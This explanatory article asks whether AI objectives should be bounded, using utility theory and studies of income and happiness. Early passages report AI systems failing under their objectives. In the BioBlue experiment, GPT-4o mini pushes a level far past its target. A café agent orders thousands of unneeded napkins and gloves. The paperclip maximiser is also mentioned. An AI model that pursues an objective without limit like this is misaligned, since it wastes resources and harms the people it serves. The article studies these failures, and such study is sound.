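# Should AI systems keep pursuing improvement once human wellbeing levels off?

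## What does it mean for wellbeing to level off or for an objective to be bounded?

Few doubt that a thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the gains from extra resources eventually shrink to nothing, and whether there is a maximum level of wellbeing that any life could reach. This matters for AI because engineers often build a system around an objective, a quantity that the system tries to make as large as it can. If more of some good keeps raising the objective after people have stopped benefiting, the system has reason to go on producing that good, using up resources and taking risks without helping anyone.

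*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) illustrates such excess with a small experiment. It gave two language models (programs that generate text) a task modelled on how organisms keep their internal conditions steady. Each model had to keep two levels near a target of 100. At each of 100 steps, it replied with the amount to add to each level, while random fluctuations moved both levels up or down. The model earned one point for every unit it added, but when a level was more than ten units from its target, it lost ten points for each unit of that distance.

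In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to target for the first several steps, then began raising the second. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and continued to add larger amounts with brief pauses. By step 100 the second level was 10,978 above its target and the first was 3 above. At step 99 the model earned 325 points for the units it added and, under the task's scoring rule, lost about 110,000 for the excess.

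Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked that extreme run to illustrate a failure. GPT-4o mini and the other model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, are small and old. Some runs went well to the end, and both models mostly succeeded when they had only one level to manage. The runaway behaviour also doesn't prove that the model had an unlimited goal. One explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is self-imitation, in which a model continues the pattern of its own earlier answers. The same caution applies to a case that Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An AI agent at a café in Stockholm ordered 6,000 napkins, along with 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and a member of the startup behind the trial guessed that the agent had lost track of its past orders. Because behaviour alone is a poor guide to an objective, it helps to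 have a way of writing the objective down.

### Utility functions

Decision theorists write objectives as utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and ranks gambles by their average number, weighted by probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when she thinks rain is 60% likely. She assigns 5 to staying dry while carrying the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so she takes it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would average 4.4 and taking it would yield 4, so she would leave it.

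So the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter, as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every number or multiplying them all by the same positive factor changes no choice. We can therefore interpret the shape of a utility curve but not its height.

Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today usually take it to be preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to be how good an outcome objectively is. The same utility curve can therefore describe how much a person enjoys something, how much she wants it, or how much good it does.

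### Five shapes that people confuse

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that a ducat is worth less to a person as she gets richer. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a resource adds less than the one before. Returns can diminish whether or not the total has a ceiling, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Let c be the amount of some resource. The simplest utility function is linear, u = c. Each unit adds the same value, so doubling the amount doubles the value.

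The logarithm, u = ln c, has diminishing returns but no upper bound. Every doubling of c adds about 0.69 to u, whether from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. Utility reaches 20 at about 485 million units and 21 only at about 1.3 billion. Bernoulli's example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, which a rich man could sensibly buy for 9,000 and a pauper could not. Logarithmic utility gives the same result. For someone with 100,000 ducats, buying the ticket is as good as having a sure 100,504, so he should buy it. For someone with 10,000, buying it is as good as having a sure 4,583, so he should not.

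Pihlakas and Kuriakose used logarithmic rewards in another test, where the model divided ten units per step between two growing totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku eventually put all ten into the first total, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By then, adding ten units to the second total would have earned nearly seven times as much reward as adding them to the first.

A function can also rise forever and still stay below a fixed ceiling. With u = 1 − 1/c, each extra unit of c raises u, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Utility here is bounded but not satiable, because more is always better, though the gains soon become tiny. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "resource-satiable" values, which can be mostly satisfied with modest resources, can have this shape.) By contrast, a capped function such as u = min(c, 2), the smaller of c and 2, describes a satiable preference,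 one that is fully met at 2 units and gains nothing from more.

In the fifth case, more does harm. *Marginal utility* is the utility added by the next unit, and *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) extends the usual curve to the region where it turns negative, so that total utility peaks and then falls. The peak can move with time. Someone eating one slice of food after another soon has too much, but after a two-hour wait they are hungry again and welcome the next slice. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* uses examples from living things, which keep temperature, hunger and social contact within tolerable ranges, and adds that excess is harmful even for the objective that was maximised. For example, a body that overheats has failed to regulate its temperature. The usual complaint about the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary machine that makes paperclips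 without end, is instead that it sacrifices everything else to them.

The table puts numbers on the five, with c − c²/4, which peaks at 2 units, standing in for the harmful case.

| Utility function | Gain from 1 to 2 units | Gain from 100 to 200 units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (linear) | 1 | 100 | none |
| ln c (logarithmic) | 0.69 | 0.69 | none |
| 1 − 1/c (bounded, never satiated) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1, never reached |
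| min(c, 2) (capped) | 1 | 0 | 2, reached at 2 units |
| c − c²/4 (harmful past a point) | 0.25 | −7,400 | 1, reached at 2 units |

Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, values are comparable only within each row. Going from 100 to 200 units is worth a hundred times as much as going from 1 to 2 under the linear function, the same under the logarithm, a hundredth as much under 1 − 1/c, and nothing under the cap.

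The difference between the last two rows matters for design. Under the capped function, 200 units are as good as 2, so a system has no reason to go beyond 2 and no reason to avoid doing so, unless its objective also includes some penalty for the extra units. Only the function with a peak gives the system a reason to avoid the excess.

### When the standard formula has a ceiling

Economists usually put diminishing returns into a single formula with one adjustable number, η (the Greek letter eta):

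u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), with u(c) = ln c when η = 1.

The number η sets how fast returns diminish. *CRRA-utility* (2013), a University of Oslo course note, derives the marginal utility as c^(−η). With η = 1, someone with twice as much gets half as much utility from the next unit, and with η = 2 she gets a quarter as much.

To see where the ceiling comes from, measure everything from one unit. The gain from 1 to c is

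(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η).

If η is below 1, the exponent 1−η is positive, so c^(1−η) and the gain both grow without limit. If η is above 1, the exponent is negative, so c^(1−η) shrinks toward zero as c rises and the gain approaches 1/(η−1) without passing it. At η = 1 the expression becomes zero divided by zero, but its limit as η approaches 1 is ln c, which has no ceiling. Three rows of the table belong to this family: η = 0 gives the linear function, η = 1 the logarithm, and η = 2 gives 1 − 1/c after adding the harmless constant 1. The capped function lies outside the family because its marginal utility falls to zero, which never happens under the formula.

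*Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* argues that, within realistic limits on wealth, values of η outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 imply gambling choices that almost nobody would make. That range includes values on both sides of 1, the border between unbounded and bounded utility, so it doesn't settle whether wellbeing has a ceiling. Even at η = 1.15, the ceiling is remote. A person starting from one unit would need about a hundred times as much to get halfway to it, and more than four million times as much to get nine tenths of the way.

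Whether a ceiling exists can therefore be almost irrelevant to choices within ordinary experience. For example, Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, built a bounded version of the standard formula, which causes technical problems in macroeconomic models because it is unbounded. The two functions are identical except when consumption is very small or very large, so no one could distinguish them using observations from the middle of the range.

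### Learning the shape from what people do

That is a practical difficulty for value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices, ratings or words so that a system can act on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach, in which the designer assumes that people choose roughly as if they were maximizing a utility function, and the system searches for the function that best explains their behaviour. The standard way to formalize "roughly" is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably.

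If β = 1 and someone chooses between 100 units and 200, the model predicts that she picks 200 two times in three if her utility is ln c, about 50.1% of the time if it is 1 − 1/c, and exactly half the time if it is min(c, 2). A system would therefore need a very large number of such choices to distinguish the second case, in which she always wants slightly more, from the third, in which she has had enough.

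Without some such assumption about mistakes, behaviour may reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well, and assumes only that her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time. In general, an observer can then learn only which action she prefers in each situation, not how much she prefers it to the alternatives. Those differences in strength of preference give a utility curve its shape.

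Designers can instead build the levelling off into the objective. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a utility function with a hard bound that an option must meet and a soft bound that the user would like it to meet. Past the soft bound, utility rises more slowly, and it begins to level off at a "saturation point" 3.9 times as far from the hard bound as the soft bound is. With a hard bound of 10 and a soft bound of 20, saturation would begin at 49. An earlier version used a multiplier of 2, which Chen and colleagues raised because the higher figure was more robust in interactive use. The point at which utility levels off in such a system is therefore partly an engineering choice, and it does not show when users have had enough.

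### Three claims that do not follow from one another

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences are a poor stand-in for what people value or what is good for them. Weighing that objection requires some account of wellbeing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what ultimately makes someone's life go well, unlike wealth, which is valuable only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in their own right and not merely because she enjoys or wants them.

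We can now distinguish three claims. The first is that wellbeing levels off as resources increase. This is a claim about what money and goods do for people, and studies of income and happiness bear directly on it. The second is that human preferences are satiable, which is a claim about what people want. The third is that an AI system is safer with a bounded objective, which is a claim about engineering.

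Suppose another million dollars would not change a rich woman's moods, friendships or opinion of her life. Her wellbeing has levelled off, at least on a hedonist's view. But she may still take another million whenever someone offers it, and work weekends to get it, in which case her preference for money is not satiable.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a starker example of the gap between wanting and benefiting. In it, a free and plentiful drug causes a strong desire for itself every morning, gives no pleasure, and brings suffering to anyone who goes without. An addict satisfies one strong desire a day but seems no better off for it. Desire theorists can answer that desires about the shape of one's whole life should count for more, and that most people would prefer not to become addicts. They can also dispute the case of the rich woman, since on their view getting what she wants does benefit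 her. But even on their view, her wanting more doesn't show that her wellbeing hasn't leveled off. If the benefit follows 1 − 1/c, her wellbeing flattens out below a ceiling even though every further dollar still benefits her.

Satiable preferences do not settle whether a system's objective should be bounded either. Each person wants one course of a vaccine and has no use for a second. If a system's objective is the number of people it protects, that objective grows linearly even though each person's preference is capped. This is not obviously a mistake, because the thousandth person gains as much as the first. Anyone who wants to bound this objective has to argue from the errors the system is likely to make, or from what it would sacrifice to reach the last few people.

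A bound on the objective can be justified even if people are insatiable. An engineer may distrust a proxy objective, the measurable target that stands in for what people care about, once its score goes far outside the range anyone has checked. That distrust is a reason to cap the score or to have the system accept any option that is good enough (satisficing).

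## Does wellbeing stop rising as people and countries get richer?

Researchers can partly answer whether wellbeing levels off as resources increase by using surveys, which measure wellbeing in two ways. Some ask for a life evaluation, an overall rating of one's life, usually on a ladder from 0 (the worst life the person could have) to 10 (the best). Others ask about emotional wellbeing, which is how a person feels from moment to moment or day to day. People who rate their lives highly are not always cheerful, so money could raise one measure without changing the other.

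Researchers usually compare both with the logarithm of income, which treats every doubling of income as an equal step. If each doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing, the graph is a straight line. Most researchers accept that each extra dollar adds less to wellbeing as income rises, but they disagree about whether doublings also stop adding to it above some income.

### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Kahneman and Deaton (2010), *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. They analysed more than 450,000 responses that the polling company Gallup collected from US residents in 2008 and 2009. People answered yes or no to questions about whether they had felt various emotions the day before. Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers on happiness, enjoyment and frequent smiling into one measure, and those on worry and sadness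 into another. Gallup also asked about stress and included the ladder question.

Feelings improved with income up to a point. People in households earning $90,000 to $120,000 felt about as good as those in households earning more, and their rates of positive feeling differed by a third of a percentage point. On the ladder, the richer group still scored 0.23 points higher, a gap far too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional gains stop somewhere in the next bracket down, $60,000 to $90,000. The famous figure of $75,000 is the middle of that bracket.

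Below that income, lack of money also made other troubles worse. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, 38% of those with a headache reported worry or sadness, compared with 19% of those without one. Among people with less than $1,000 a month, the figures were 70% and 38%.

*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Across 1,725,994 reports, average feeling rose in a straight line with log income, and the slope was nearly the same up to $80,000 (0.109) as above it (0.110).

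Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from a ceiling effect, in which answers reach the top of a scale even though what it measures can still rise. For example, someone who was mildly content yesterday and someone who was delighted would both say yes when asked whether they felt happy. If higher earners are delighted more often, a yes-or-no survey will miss it. In the studies that found a plateau, over 70% of the poorest people's answers about positive feelings were at the maximum, as were well over 80% of richer people's. On Killingsworth's continuous scale, only 5.5% of reports were at the maximum.

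Killingsworth's participants volunteered, so they may differ from the general population, although their incomes closely matched the US census distribution. He argues that only a very particular kind of bias in the sample could produce such a straight line.

The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone reports together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Averages can hide differences between happy and unhappy people, so they ranked the people in each income bracket by happiness and compared those of equal rank across brackets. At the 15th percentile (where 15% of the bracket are less happy), happiness rose by 1.90 points on a 100-point scale for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in income (one unit of log income), up to $100,000. Above $100,000, the same increase in income raised happiness by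 0.34 points, too little to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile the rise was almost the same below and above $100,000, at 1.33 and 1.21 points, and at the 85th happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

There was a plateau, but only among the least happy 15 to 20%. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that high incomes cannot relieve the miseries that remain, such as bereavement or clinical depression. They also think Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness without realizing it. They compare the measure to a memory test that nearly every healthy person passes, which can be used to gauge the severity of dementia but not to rank people with normal memories. The 2010 paper's conclusion would have been right if it had described its measure as one of unhappiness.

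These comparisons are between different people at one time. The person at the 15th percentile among those earning $50,000 is not the person at that percentile among those earning $200,000, and the study did not follow anyone as their income rose. The effect is also small. The median happiness scores of households on $15,000 and on $250,000, about four doublings apart, differed by five points out of 100. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a roughly fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether the day people were asked about fell on a weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

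Some surveys don't find even that much. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* (Kudrna and Kushlev, 2022) found that, overall, happiness did not rise with income. It used a nationally representative survey in which 33,976 Americans described what they had done the day before and rated their happiness during three of those activities from 0 to 6. People earning $35,000 to $40,000 were 0.16 points happier than those earning $150,000 or more, after adjusting for age, health and other traits. That comparison singles out one of sixteen income brackets, so it deserves less weight than the overall result. Answers bunching at the top of the scale are unlikely to explain the lack of a rise, because the average was 4.38 out of 6. A higher income may improve daily mood so little that the gain shows up only with many reports per person.

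### How the plateau moves with the fitted line

The 2023 reanalysis assumed that any change would come at $100,000, roughly the old threshold after inflation. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, instead used the same data to choose the threshold. For each candidate income, he fitted one straight line to the people below it and another to the people above it. He then chose the income that gave the smallest total squared distance between people's scores and the lines. The best-fitting threshold was between $175,000 and $250,000. When he set it at $200,000, happiness was flat above that income, both on average and at each of the five percentiles he examined.

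Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, showed that this result depends on letting the fitted line jump. Write w for wellbeing, y for income and τ (the Greek letter tau) for the threshold. In the jump model that Bennedsen used,

w = α + β ln y up to τ, and w = γ + δ ln y above τ.

The two lines have separate starting heights, α and γ, as well as separate slopes, so they need not meet at τ. Derlin and colleagues compared this with a kink model,

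w = a + b ln y up to τ, and w = a + b ln y + c(ln y − ln τ) above τ.

The extra term is zero at y = τ, so the two parts of the line always meet there. Above τ, the slope changes from b to b + c.

A made-up example shows how the choice of model can determine whether an analyst finds a plateau. Suppose seven income groups, each earning twice as much as the one before, have average scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the analyst puts the threshold midway between the fourth and fifth. In the jump model, the best fit rises by 1 point per doubling, jumps from 4.5 to 6 at the threshold, and then stays flat, which suggests a plateau. In the kink model, the best fit rises by about 1.24 points per doubling before the threshold and about 0.45 after it, which suggests a continuing rise. The jump accounts for the top three groups' advantage over the rest, so the flat slope after it reflects only that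 those three groups have equal scores.

Something similar happens in the real data. With a kink at $200,000, the slope was 0.116 below the threshold and 0.090 above it, and the upper slope was clearly positive (p = 0.008, so chance alone would produce a slope this far from zero less than 1% of the time). When Derlin and colleagues estimated the kink's location from the data, they got $500,000. The estimated slope above that was negative, at −0.276, but too uncertain to rule out rising happiness. Everyone earning more than $500,000 falls into a single bracket, so the estimate depends heavily on that bracket's average. With a kink at $300,000, the upper slope was close to flat, at 0.021, but the change in slope was not statistically significant.

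The jump model fits slightly better, but it is bound to because it has fewer restrictions. Taken literally, it implies that a household becomes noticeably happier when its income rises from $199,999 to $200,001, and nobody has suggested why that should happen. The kink model is more believable on this point, though Derlin and colleagues doubt that either model gives the true shape. The smartphone data therefore give little reason to think that average mood stops improving below $200,000. Above that, there are only three income brackets, too few to show whether it does.

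### Millionaires and gifts of $10,000

Surveys of the public include few very rich people, so in 2024 Killingsworth added two groups of them from earlier studies. He compared the life satisfaction of more than 33,000 working Americans with that of millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. On a 7-point scale, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy groups close to 6. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported the result in July, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes the comparison.

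The wellbeing gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle earners and the poor. This doesn't show that money matters more at the top, because the same pattern can appear if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Suppose low earners make $25,000 a year and middle earners make three times as much, $75,000. For the next gap to be three times as large, income would have to triple three more times, to about $2 million a year.

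This evidence is weaker than the smartphone data because the groups come from separate surveys that recruited people differently and used similar but not identical questions. One of the wealthy samples seems to date from 1985, judging by a remark from Killingsworth quoted in Moneywise. The wealthy groups also reported only their life satisfaction, so the comparison does not directly address the dispute about mood. In *The Happiness of Millionaires*, Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues studied more than four thousand millionaires and found that richer ones were happier only above about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and then only modestly.

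None of this shows that money causes the difference, because cheerful people may earn more, or good health may raise both income and mood. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) tested for causation with an experiment in which anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, while a control group received nothing. The recipients became substantially happier than the control group, and Kaiser and Oswald (2022) note in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function* that the effect lasted at least six months. Dwyer thinks the feeling probably fades slowly, according to Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*.

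In *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You*, Pinker reports that a $10,000 gift raised happiness three times as much in lower-income countries as in higher-income ones. Within a country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people earning $100,000. The gain therefore shrinks as income rises, but more slowly than a logarithm predicts. For someone earning $10,000, the gift doubles a year's income, which is worth ln 2 = 0.69 on the log scale. For someone earning $100,000, it adds a tenth, worth ln 1.1 = 0.095. The poorer person should therefore gain about seven times as much, or nearly ten times as much if both spread the money over ten years.

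A windfall may excite everyone a little, whatever their income. Basic Income Today reported gains for households with incomes below $123,000, but 200 recipients in seven countries are too few to identify an income at which gains stop. The experiment is good evidence that money makes people happier, and does so more for the poor, but much weaker evidence of exactly how happiness changes with income.

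### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. In its modern form, the Easterlin paradox is that richer people are happier than poorer people at any one time, but populations do not necessarily become happier as they grow richer.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008, using surveys from many more countries, and updated their analysis with Daniel Sacks in 2010. They found that people in richer countries report higher wellbeing and that wellbeing tends to rise with economic growth. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, converted the 2010 estimates to the 0–10 scale. Across countries, wellbeing was 0.85 points higher for each additional unit of log income per head. Within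 countries over time, the increase was 1.16 points in one set of surveys and 0.49 in another.

Oparina and colleagues then made their own estimates using about 1.5 million answers to Gallup's ladder question from 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Within a country, people whose log income was one unit higher scored about 0.4 points higher on the ladder, after adjustment for age, health, education and similar traits. The difference was nearly the same in rich and poor countries, which suggests that money still matters to people in rich countries.

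Oparina and colleagues estimated how countries' average wellbeing varies with log income per head, first adjusting for population traits such as age and unemployment. They then added five social variables: social support (having someone to count on), healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity, and perceived corruption.

| Ladder points per unit of log national income | Without social variables | With social variables |
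|---|---|---|
| Comparing all countries | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Comparing low-income countries | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Comparing high-income countries | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Within low-income countries over time | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Within high-income countries over time | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Oparina and colleagues found that income had a statistically significant effect in low-income countries, with or without the social variables. Among high-income countries, richer ones were clearly happier, but adding those variables cut the income effect by four fifths, and it was no longer significant. Growth within high-income countries over time had no significant effect in any version of the analysis. Results for middle-income countries were mixed.

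The meaning of that drop depends on how the social variables relate to income and wellbeing. Economic growth might give people more freedom, for instance by improving a country's institutions, and that freedom might make them happier. Freedom would then be a mediator, a step on the path from income to wellbeing, and holding it constant would understate income's benefit by leaving out that path. Alternatively, freedom might both help an economy grow and directly make people happier. It would then be a confounder, a common cause of income and wellbeing. Some of the apparent benefit of income would be due to freedom, and holding freedom constant would give the right answer.

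Oparina and colleagues find support for both possibilities in earlier research. Rich countries can afford better health care, but healthy workers are also more productive. Growth can reduce corruption, and corruption can discourage investment. For social support, they lean toward confounding, because adjusting for it made income look less beneficial. If wealth weakened friendships, as it might through greater mobility in rich countries, the adjustment would have made income look more beneficial. They conclude that growth in rich countries helps people mainly through social institutions, if it helps at all.

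The finding of "no significant effect" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The adjusted comparison covers only 36 high-income countries, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of income runs from −0.35 to 0.98. That range includes zero, but also 0.4, the slope among individuals, and values more than twice as large. The time series cover only 11 years, which makes it hard to separate lasting growth from booms and recessions. Longer surveys in the United States, Germany and Australia show no upward trend in wellbeing despite economic growth. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that both daily feelings and life satisfaction improved with national income, including within countries over time, though it makes no claim about causes.

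### Other people's incomes

One explanation for the paradox is that people care about relative income, or how much they have compared with others. Suppose wellbeing depends on income y and the national average m as follows:

wellbeing = a ln y + b ln(y/m).

If one person's income doubles while everyone else's stays the same, both terms rise, and she gains (a + b) × ln 2. If everyone's income doubles, y/m does not change, and each person gains only a × ln 2. With a and b both at 0.2, a private doubling adds 0.28 points and a general doubling adds half that. If a were zero, richer people would always be happier than poorer ones, but growth would make nobody happier, which is Easterlin's pattern.

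On this account, income should matter less between countries than between neighbours, because the people in a country cannot all be richer than its average. Oparina and colleagues found the reverse before they added the social variables, with figures of 0.62 between countries and 0.4 between individuals. With the social variables, the figure for countries was 0.35, just below the one for individuals. Relative income may well matter, but on its own it explains the worldwide pattern poorly. Among rich countries alone, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that only relative income matters.

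Unequal growth would also weaken the link between national income and average wellbeing, even if people didn't compare their incomes with others'. If ten people each earn $50,000 and all their incomes double, their average wellbeing rises by 0.28 points, at 0.4 points per log unit of income. If one person's income rises to $550,000 instead and the others' stay the same, the group's total income still doubles, but average wellbeing rises by less than 0.10 points. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* gives this as part of the explanation for flat happiness in the United States, where the incomes of lower earners have grown more slowly than those of the rich in recent decades, even in percentage terms.

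People can also be satisfied with very little money. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents who live largely by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Many identify as Indigenous. Only 64% of the households received any cash during the study, and estimated income at most sites was under $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was still 6.8 out of 10, compared with Gallup's average of 6.7 for high-income countries. Four sites averaged above 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

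The two averages are not quite comparable, because Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with life, while Gallup asks them to place themselves on the ladder. In recent surveys of the same countries, average answers to the satisfaction question were about a point higher, and the difference tends to be larger at low incomes. Subtracting a point would put these communities at 5.8, still well above the ladder average of 4.5 for low-income countries.

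Across the 19 sites, too, life satisfaction rose with income, by about 0.9 points for a tenfold difference, not far from the 1.2 in Gallup's comparison of countries. But satisfaction at a given income was much higher at these sites than in Gallup's comparison. Individual wealth accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's scores, and adding the village where they lived raised this to 35%. Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support, trust and closeness to nature as possible reasons, though their survey does not show which of these matters. Wellbeing can rise as people get richer, but it can also rise without a change in income, which may need few resources.

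### What a score out of ten can show

At 0.4 points per unit of log income, doubling an income adds 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28 points. Gaining a full point takes about 12 times the income, so someone with $50,000 a year would need roughly $600,000. If that person started at the rich-country average of 6.7, reaching a perfect 10 would take another 3.3 points, or 3.3 / 0.4 = 8.25 log units. That is about 3,800 times the original income, or roughly $190 million a year.

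Even this estimate may overstate how much money raises wellbeing. Oparina and colleagues also analysed surveys that follow the same people for years in Britain, Germany and Australia, and found a slope only a quarter to a half as steep as in comparisons between different people. At half the slope, reaching 10 would take about 15 million times the income.

The logarithm is itself a guess about the shape. In the standard formula for diminishing returns, it corresponds to η = 1, and any higher value of η implies a ceiling. The economists Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated η at 1.26, according to *Inequality and Social Rank*, a study of income, status and life satisfaction. At that value, someone with twice the income gets about 42% as much from the next dollar, instead of 50%. *Inequality and Social Rank* uses the figure to simulate taking a quarter of the income of the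 richest tenth of an unequal country and sharing it among the poorest tenth. Wellbeing rises by about 11% in the poorest group and falls by about 1% in the richest. (The exact percentages depend on where the formula puts zero.)

An estimate of 1.26 is somewhat above the range of 0.75 to 1.15 that seems reasonable based on people's choices between gambles. It also greatly changes predictions far from ordinary experience. The table starts from a ladder score of 6.7, where both curves have a slope of 0.4 points per log unit.

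| Income multiplied by | Predicted score if η = 1 | Predicted score if η = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.98 | 6.95 |
| 10 | 7.62 | 7.39 |
| 100 | 8.54 | 7.77 |
| 3,800 | 10.00 | 8.06 |
| any larger amount | above 10 | never above 8.24 |

After a doubling, the two predictions differ by 0.03 points, which almost no survey could detect. After a hundredfold increase, they differ by more than three quarters of a point, but few surveys contain many people that rich.

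More data on the rich would not settle the matter, because nobody knows exactly how people turn their feelings into numbers, a relationship Kaiser and Oswald call the reporting function. In their example, happiness rises in a straight line with income, but people are reluctant to give themselves a 9 or a 10, as teachers in some countries almost never give full marks. Reported happiness then flattens even though actual happiness does not. The same habit could turn a true η of 1 into an estimate of 1.26, leading an analyst to infer a ceiling that did not exist. Kaiser and Oswald suspect that the diminishing returns in Dwyer and Dunn's experiment are real, but consider the problem unsolved.

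Comparisons over time have a further problem, because people may reinterpret the scale as life improves. The top of the ladder is the best life the respondent can imagine for herself. If a woman's life and the best life she can imagine both become a fifth better over thirty years, she is as far from the top as before and gives the same 7. Easterlin's flat trends could therefore hide real progress. Ladder scores alone cannot distinguish this reinterpretation from hedonic adaptation, in which feelings tend to drift back after a change and the improvement in how she feels actually fades.

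A bounded scale also can't show that wellbeing is bounded. The highest possible answer is 10, so average scores must eventually level off however much people's lives improve. A logarithmic curve must also eventually stop fitting the answers, because it predicts scores above 10 for anyone rich enough. That failure would come from the questionnaire's upper limit, and a person who answered 10 might still have room for a better life.

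## Do improvements in life wear off?

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people get used to whatever they have. A raise or a new house lifts people's mood for a while, but their expectations rise to match and they end up about as happy as before. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill. If they were right, each improvement raises wellbeing only for a time, and researchers cannot tell from a single survey whether a gain will last.

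Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea in 1978 by interviewing 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and 22 others for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday activities such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

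The winners and accident victims were more than a point apart in happiness, though people often retell the study as if the two groups had ended up equally happy. The accident victims still scored above the middle of the scale, which is higher than many people would guess.

The similarity between the winners and the comparison group means little, because each group had only 22 people. A difference had to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit. (About two thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) The study also didn't measure happiness before the win or the accident, so it relied on people's memories. The accident victims remembered a happier past than the other groups did, perhaps out of nostalgia.

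Replication Index (2026), a website about the reliability of psychological research, objects more broadly that adaptation theory does not explain lasting happiness, such as that of couples who share their lives happily for 50 years or more.

### Marriage, bereavement, unemployment and disability

In panel surveys, researchers question the same people year after year, so they can compare people's life satisfaction before an event and long after it. Andrew Clark, Ed Diener, Yannis Georgellis and Richard Lucas (2008) used 20 years of German panel data and found results consistent, on average, with a full return to earlier life satisfaction after marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and the death of a spouse. But men who stayed unemployed showed little sign of getting used to it.

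In an earlier study of the German panel, the same four researchers found that widowed people took most of a decade to get near their previous level of satisfaction. Disability seems even harder to adapt to. Lucas (2007) followed people in Germany and Britain who developed a long-term disability, and found that their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the next several years.

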